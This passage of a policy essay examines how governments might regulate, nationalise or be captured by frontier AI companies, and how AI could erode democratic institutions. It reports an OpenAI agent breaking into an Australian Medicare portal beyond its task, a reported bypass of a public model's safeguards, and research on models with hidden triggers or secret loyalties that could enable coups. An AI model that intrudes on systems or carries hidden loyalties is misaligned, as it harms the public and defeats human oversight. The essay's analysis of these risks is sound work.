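The government also had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that officials and companies were improvising because nobody had settled who had the authority to decide. A cloud provider can matter in such a dispute because the developer may depend on it for computing power.

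Congress is considering three ways to settle the question. Under all three bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
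- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of them was law on 4 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, an arrangement that began as voluntary in June became something close to a licensing system within six months. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

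Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it immediately. If AI capability doubled every 3.6 months, it would be 32 times as high by then. The law might still work, but the regulator would have to write rules for models that nobody had seen.

Licensing also gives a state only limited control over a company. A regulator can stop a company from selling a model but can't make it build one that the army wants. If the law covers only releases, the company can keep using a blocked model for its own research.

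### Emergency powers and a government-run project

The US government's main legal route to more direct control is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the act mostly works by making companies complete government orders before anyone else's. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard writes that the government has used it to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. AI companies increasingly resemble heavy industry because they now control so much land, power supply and computing equipment.

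The act therefore suits computing power quite well. If a company had 100,000 chips and the government ordered work that needed 30,000 of them, the company's other customers would have to wait. It is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a company retrain a model to do something the company had refused to allow. The Atlantic, as cited by Claw Times, reported that Hegseth threatened to try during the dispute over Claude, saying the act would let him force Anthropic to hand over its technology on the government's terms.

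An outright seizure could fail in court. During the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized an AI company without authorisation might lose in the same way. But in a takeoff lasting only a few months, the government might copy the company's models and use them for two months before the court ruled.

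Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known forecast of a government takeover, predicting "some form of government AGI [artificial general intelligence] project" by 2027 or 2028. He did not think a start-up could handle superintelligence. He imagined AI companies agreeing to merge their research into a national effort and Congress paying for enormous numbers of chips and power plants, an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's work with aircraft makers than to a seizure.

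Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked these forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of Aschenbrenner's technological predictions were doing well, but most of his political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. His deadline has not passed, though, and the government has moved closer to the companies in the past six months.

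The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the United States further:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, such as greatly lowering the barriers to making biological weapons.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models, and want guaranteed access and the power to override their makers.
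- A Chinese breakthrough alarms Washington.

The dispute over Claude suggests that the third is partly here already. But it points towards contracts with stricter terms, since the armed forces want reliable access and don't need to own a company that also sells coding tools and chatbots. Still, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which suggests that some politicians want to keep nationalization as an option.

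A government project could begin without nationalisation. Besides nationalisation, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a separate state project and a partnership with companies. A separate project would need chips and researchers that the companies already have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects a partnership, because the American government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades and would want willing partners.

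### How China and the Gulf states do it

China's government has more power over its companies than the American government has, so it has less need to own them. It can require companies to register their models, direct state-owned firms to buy from them, and influence who gets computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to controlling what its AI companies do.

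In January 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion. The state also uses "special management shares", which work somewhat like golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. By comparison, the American government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel and got no board seat.

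The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. A workplace with at least three Party members is supposed to have one, and Chinese law requires companies to support its activities. These organisations give the Party people inside the company who can report on it and pass on instructions. They vary in influence, and having one doesn't mean that the Party chooses which models a company trains.

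Too much state control could damage the AI companies that China needs. The best ones depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and open research. If the government absorbed one into a ministry, its engineers might leave and new models might come more slowly. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to try stricter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions before it formally takes over a company. Beijing might go further in a war over Taiwan, or if an essential company resisted the state's guidance.

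The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, while American intelligence agencies already use American models. This is a reason to doubt that China's private companies are simply part of its army, though not a strong one, because such work would be secret.

The Gulf states rely much more on ownership. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company it launched in 2025, and Emirati state investors have large stakes in G42. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser.

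These investments give the Emirates income and a relationship with the leading companies, but the companies remain under American law. If the US government barred a company from supplying the Emirates, MGX could not reverse that decision by voting its shares. Saudi Arabia can give Humain orders, but Humain doesn't build the world's most capable models. Ownership gives a state control of frontier AI only if the company, its computers and most of its staff are subject to that state's laws. Today, the states that meet this condition are mainly the United States and China.

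### Whether states should nationalise AI

Supporters of public ownership differ in whether they want money from AI companies, control over them, or both. Bernie Sanders's proposal would give the public half the value of the AI companies. If AI replaced many workers, owning the companies would give the public an income that didn't depend on wages, although a government that only wanted the money could tax the companies instead. Half of the votes would also let the government block any decision that needed a majority, but it could not win a vote alone.

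Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", which public institutions build and run in the open as an alternative to corporate models. Switzerland has done this on a small scale. In September 2025, two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with public weights and documented training data. A project like this doesn't require anyone to seize a company, but it leaves the most powerful models in private hands, because Apertus is far less capable than frontier models.

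The main argument for taking over the frontier companies is security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that centralising AI development may be crucial for governments to keep their monopoly on violence. A government that owned all the American companies could also stop them from cutting safety tests short to beat one another. It would still have to worry about China, and it might be tempted to race harder than the companies had.

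Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is a prominent opponent of this kind of control. He favours "permissionless innovation", in which people can try new technologies without first asking the government, which deals with harms as they appear. In 1994 he described how government policy had helped AT&T become a telephone monopoly. He worries that AI licensing could protect large companies in the same way, since they can pay for lawyers and wait out the delays.

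Thierer's argument is strong for technologies whose mistakes are small enough to correct, but weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, where the first mistake might kill millions. His warning about monopoly applies more to nationalisation than to licensing, because merging several AI companies into one state project would remove competition altogether.

Owning part of an AI company also gives a government a financial reason to avoid safety delays. Suppose it owned half of a company worth $1 trillion, and a safety delay would cut the company's value by 10 percent. The delay would cost the government $50 billion. With a 5 percent stake it would lose $5 billion, and a regulator with no shares would lose nothing. An official deciding whether a model is safe shouldn't also have to worry about how the decision will affect a public fund.

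A government can take a majority stake in a company without ruining it. The United States took about 60 percent of the carmaker General Motors in 2009 and sold its last shares in 2013. The government lost around $11 billion, but the company survived. However, General Motors was bankrupt and had no other source of money, and its factories couldn't leave for a competitor the way AI researchers can. For a government that wants to prevent dangerous releases, a licensing law seems better than ownership, because it lets the government veto a release without the cost of running the company or an interest in its profits.

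### Companies that gain control of the state

Kokotajlo has raised the opposite possibility, that an AI company could gain control of its government. It could do this legally, by getting the rules it wanted through lobbying and making itself so useful that officials felt unable to refuse it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have increasingly presented themselves as essential to national security when lobbying. Anthropic, for example, urged the government to remove barriers to "rapid AI deployment" and warned that the country's technological lead was at risk. A politician who accepts that argument will find it hard to vote for anything that slows the companies down.

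In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under current law. Anthropic was in court at the time, trying to limit the Pentagon's power over contractors. It could lose that case and still gain freedom if Congress adopted its draft.

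AI companies don't all want the same laws, which makes it harder for any one of them to take control. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more safety rules. This competition would be a weaker check if one company got far ahead of the others, or if they all agreed on something that most voters opposed.

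Government shareholding could strengthen AI companies' influence. A public fund that pays dividends from OpenAI's profits would give millions of households a reason to want those profits to grow. Altman's offer might therefore align the state's interests with the company's without giving the state any more control.

A state's dependence on an AI company is harder to see and to reverse than lobbying. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, when other American companies offered models that could replace it. Suppose instead that one company's AI did 90 percent of the work in a tax office, and the office had let most of its staff go. In a dispute, the company could threaten to withdraw its AI, which would leave the office with too few people to do the work. A contract might forbid this, but the government would have to enforce the contract while taxes went uncollected.

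The appeals court worried about a milder version of this danger, that Claude might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic was refusing to help with mass surveillance, and many people would be glad that it could. But another company could use the same power to demand a tax cut or to protect itself from an investigation.

Nationalising the company might not solve the problem. If officials can't understand or check the systems they depend on, they will still have to trust the people who built them.

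## Can a state's institutions survive its adoption of AI?

Even if a government owned every AI company in the country, its parliament, courts and civil service might no longer decide much. Turchin and colleagues expect AI-states to keep most of their laws, structure and values, but they give no reason why this should last once superhuman AI exists. The best reason to expect it is that states have adopted disruptive technologies before and kept recognisable institutions.

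### How states absorbed earlier technologies

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe how printing helped build the modern state. Printing made record-keeping easier for officials, while a growing merchant class wanted governments to protect property and enforce contracts. Industrialisation later brought crowded cities, inequality and unrest, and governments responded with social insurance, labour protections, public schools and large bureaucracies to run them. Throughout these changes, Britain's Parliament kept the supremacy over the king that it had established in 1688.

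Lawmakers had time to catch up with railways. American railway companies divided the country into time zones in 1883, and Congress wrote the zones into law in 1918. Congress could wait 35 years because trains in 1918 still worked much as they had in 1883.

Nuclear weapons arrived quickly. Congress put them under a civilian commission in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and American courts and elections carried on as before. But part of the power to start a war moved from Congress to the president without a constitutional amendment. The constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a Russian missile could arrive in about 30 minutes, so the president can order a nuclear attack alone.

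Printing is also a less comforting precedent than it seems, because many governments did not survive the roughly two centuries of upheaval after Gutenberg's first Bibles, even though the nation-state came out of them stronger. Some of Europe's worst religious wars ended only with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and England beheaded its king the following year.

Lawmakers are unlikely to get 35 years this time. The European Union took a little over three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 2,000-fold over a period that long. Society changes more slowly than test results, which gives governments some extra time, but nobody knows how much.

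### Too much state or too little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to restrain the state. They call a state that overpowers society a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Free countries are in the narrow corridor between the two. Staying there takes constant effort, because both sides keep trying to gain power.

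*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the United Kingdom and the United States inside the corridor. In its estimates, China leaves it for despotism after 1949, as Iran does after 1979, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo stays weak on both measures. These placements largely match the book's, but the models were probably trained on the book, so the placements illustrate the idea without testing it.

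Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could strengthen the state too much by making surveillance and enforcement cheap. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police mostly let them, but in 2022 Tesla had to recall self-driving software that did the same. A government with enough AI could enforce every such rule against everybody. The law would then be much stricter in practice, although no legislature had voted to change it.

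AI would also let fewer people run a government. A minister who wants to change how a tax office treats people now has to persuade thousands of officials, some of whom will object or ask awkward questions. If one AI system did the work, the minister could change its instructions in an afternoon. Bullock and colleagues expect control to end up with very few people unless governments deliberately spread it.

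The same technology could make a government fairer. American tax officials audit low-income families who claim a certain tax credit unusually often, partly because old software can check their simple returns automatically. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and also check the complicated returns of the rich.

On the other side of the corridor, companies and private citizens might adopt AI much faster than the state does. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the later paper with Bullock, imagines what would happen if the American government barely changed. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make taxes harder to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators. Neighbourhoods buy their own security drones,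 and cities eventually become company towns.

Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year, and cheap AI lawyers raise the number of new cases to 30,000 a year. The backlog then grows each year by 20,000 cases, which would take the court two years to decide. Every right that the court enforces still exists, but only people who can wait or pay for arbitration can use it. The court could adopt AI too, but in Hammond's scenario it doesn't do so in time.

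Hammond gives taxis as a small example that has already happened. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as passengers switched to companies such as Uber. The city's taxi rules still applied to taxis, but private companies set many of the rules that passengers and drivers now followed.

By the 2040s in this scenario, countries fall into three groups: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with AI-strengthened governments like Estonia's. The United States would belong to the second group but for a scattering of well-run small jurisdictions. Hammond does not expect a hard takeoff. The American government in his scenario falls apart over more than 15 years, so a slow takeoff alone wouldn't protect institutions. But this collapse depends mostly on his assumption that the government hardly adapts, and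 he expects some countries with parliamentary systems to reform much faster.

Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that governments may fall behind criminals if they adopt AI too slowly and may enable surveillance if they adopt it too quickly. Even with good software, governments need clear procedures for acting on its results. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for following up.

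### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

A country could keep every law and election and still lose much of its reason to treat people well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument about states, economies and cultures. For states, it has five steps:

1. States serve citizens partly because voters and courts make them do so, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
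2. This need helped to create institutions that now look permanent. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.
3. AI starts to supply the money, the work and the force. Governments adopt it because it costs less, obeys more reliably and is already helping their rivals.
4. Neglecting citizens then costs the state less. Strikes stop fewer services, and security forces need fewer recruits from the population they police.
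5. Elections and courts weaken as well, because politicians rely on AI to draft and explain laws that they can no longer follow themselves.

All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system kept doing exactly what its operators asked. So it doesn't require the second transition that Turchin and colleagues fear, in which a more powerful AI appears inside the state.

Bullock and colleagues cite research that supports the second step. According to this research, factory work brought many people together, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and so made democracy more likely. If that is right, part of democracy's support came from a kind of work that AI and robots could take over.

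#### A state that lives on taxes from work

In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue, and people pay most of this out of their wages. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, half of it from wages. If a training programme that costs $4 billion a year raises everybody's wages by 10 percent, it brings in an extra $5 billion a year, which is more than it costs.

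Now suppose AI cuts total wages by 90 percent, and the government replaces the lost revenue by taxing AI companies. It still raises $100 billion, but only $5 billion comes from wages. The same programme now brings in $0.5 billion and loses $3.5 billion. The law that created it hasn't changed, but the finance ministry has a reason to cut the programme. A week-long general strike that stopped all paid work would cost the government about $0.1 billion in lost wage taxes, down from about $1 billion before.

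Sales taxes wouldn't restore the connection if people lived on government payments. If a household received $100 from the state and spent it all, including $20 in sales tax, the state would only be getting back a fifth of its own money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to distribute AI's profits makes people more dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them.

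#### What oil states suggest

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Kuwait gets around 90 percent of its government revenue from oil, and in May 2024 its emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Kuwait also pays its citizens generously. This combination fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well and receive better public services while losing influence over how the country is run.

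The analogy between AI and oil wealth fails in both directions. Norway was an established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. Most countries with advanced AI industries would start out more like Norway than Kuwait, with courts, parties and newspapers that could defend themselves. Haber and Menaldo's "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) compared countries with their own pasts and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

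AI could make a state even less dependent on its people than oil does, because an AI-state might not need human soldiers, police officers or civil servants at all. Kuwait still needs them, so even a ruler who doesn't need their taxes has to keep them reasonably content.

#### What critics reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the argument soon after the paper appeared. He thought humans were unlikely to lose control in this gradual way if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AI systems where things were heading and have those systems act for them. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power.

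Kulveit and colleagues think that competition could push governments and companies away from what people want even if each AI system behaves well. Greenblatt's objection is strongest if ordinary people have AI about as good as the government's. It would be weaker if companies kept their best models for internal use, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI now want.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the paper's argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but governments in many democracies spend more on them than on any other group. Voting seems to protect people even when the state doesn't need their labour. But pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so it is unclear how well voting would protect a population in which almost nobody worked.

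Competition might also be less relentless than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If human approval makes a ministry only 5 percent slower, a rival state gains little by removing that step. But if officials need a month to check what AI could finish in an hour, keeping them could put a country much further behind. The speed of takeoff therefore affects institutions directly, as well as through the balance of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would keep the disadvantage of human approval small for longer.

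The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a related breakdown in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and compares it to the way colonialism devastated the cultures of indigenous societies. Kulveit and colleagues are more confident that the danger will arise by default, but neither they nor their critics have a way to estimate its probability.

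### When nobody can refuse an order

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide, because a leader with AI soldiers and officials would need few human supporters.

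Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1 percent. Real officers watch one another and often change sides together, so the true figure could be much higher. But if copies of one AI model replaced the commanders and one copy obeyed, the other 19 probably would too.

Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

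- A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. This could start with a reasonable-sounding demand that military AI give priority to the commander-in-chief.
- The head of an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to one person. Those models could build the same loyalty into the next generation, until the armed forces bought a model that carried it.
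- A few executives or officials could keep for themselves AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy.

Researchers have already trained small-scale examples of models that hide a harmful behaviour until a particular signal appears, so the second route isn't pure speculation. Plotters also wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the remaining forces from intervening.

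Winning power this way could also make it easier to keep. An ordinary dictator has to share money and influence with generals and police chiefs. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could dismiss even the people who helped with the coup, and strikes would have little effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs.

#### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They recommend that independent testers check models for secret loyalties, and that security be strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with a model. They also want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

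They recommend that governments let no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the armed forces buy AI from several companies. If a country bought equal shares from three suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's model would affect a third of the country's forces. A third might still be enough for a coup if the other two thirds hesitated to fire on their own side. They also want legislatures to have their own technical experts, and would avoid a single national AI project unless it was needed to reduce other risks.

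Their own proposals suggest that AI could instead make coups harder. Human soldiers can be frightened, bribed or confused about who is in charge. If every military AI system reliably refused illegal orders, a plotter would have nobody to recruit. But somebody would still have to decide which orders are illegal, and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude shows that governments may not want an AI company to decide.

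If states adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the danger would also be delayed, because two of the three routes require armies or governments to rely heavily on AI. Davidson and colleagues answer that military competition could push states to adopt it hastily. A harder problem is that sharing powerful models with more groups protects against coups but also gives more people a chance to misuse the models or lose control of them.

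They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still think safeguards would help, since some would be hard for one person to remove and others might prevent the opportunity from arising. Their strongest point may be that even leaders would have reason to agree to such rules before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them.

### What governments have done so far

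Most governments that use AI have so far given it clerical or advisory work. A US inventory begun in 2023 listed over 1,000 uses in federal agencies. Bullock and colleagues found that most involved processing data or advising officials, and none involved agents that did varied, complex work on their own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

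Using AI to write regulations brings it closer to political power. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department hoped to have a draft ready for review within 30 days, and had already used AI on an aviation rule that it had not yet published. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. If AI also summarised the comments and drafted the answers, the law would remain in force, but officials might not read what the public wrote.

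The United Arab Emirates is more ambitious. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system is meant to link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, and to suggest changes. The government forecast that the system would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. Abu Dhabi committed 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, to becoming an "AI-native" government by 2027, with every process digital and automated. A government could meet these targets for speed and coverage without writing better laws. The UAE's Federal National Council can only advise on legislation, so faster drafting takes less power from elected representatives there than it would in a parliamentary democracy.

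Estonia has moved more gradually. It aimed for 50 public-sector uses of AI by the end of 2020 and later passed 100. One system uses satellite images to check whether subsidized farmers have mown their grassland, so inspectors can concentrate on doubtful cases. Residents can look up which public bodies have viewed their personal data, though not for all of it. When foreign media reported that the country was building a robot judge, its justice ministry denied it. Estonia's experience suggests that institutions can adopt narrow AI without much damage, but officials there still make the difficult decisions.

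### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent became an unintended test of the Australian government. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get private data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially affected.

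OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

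OpenAI was responsible for about 90 percent of that three-month delay. But Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which suggests that it could have remained unaware for much longer without that email, and an agent that intended harm would not have sent one.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks, but not for recognising something this new. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so departments outside cybersecurity did not consider its wider implications early on. The review also found the timing and delivery of OpenAI's first notice inadequate.

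Australia's institutions worked better once they knew what had happened. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee questioned the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, although Sam Altman stayed away. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. A senator's request later led the government to release almost 100 pages of correspondence, including embarrassing details about the unread email.

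The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of breaches and independent checks of frontier models (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). The government also backed the review's 18 recommendations (Ofonagoro, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, 2026). It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

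Australia also has to regulate companies whose models it can't build itself. PM&C recommends encouraging them to do research and train models in the country, partly to gain leverage over them. The parliamentary committee wants Australian security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training there. A company could avoid that condition by training its models elsewhere.
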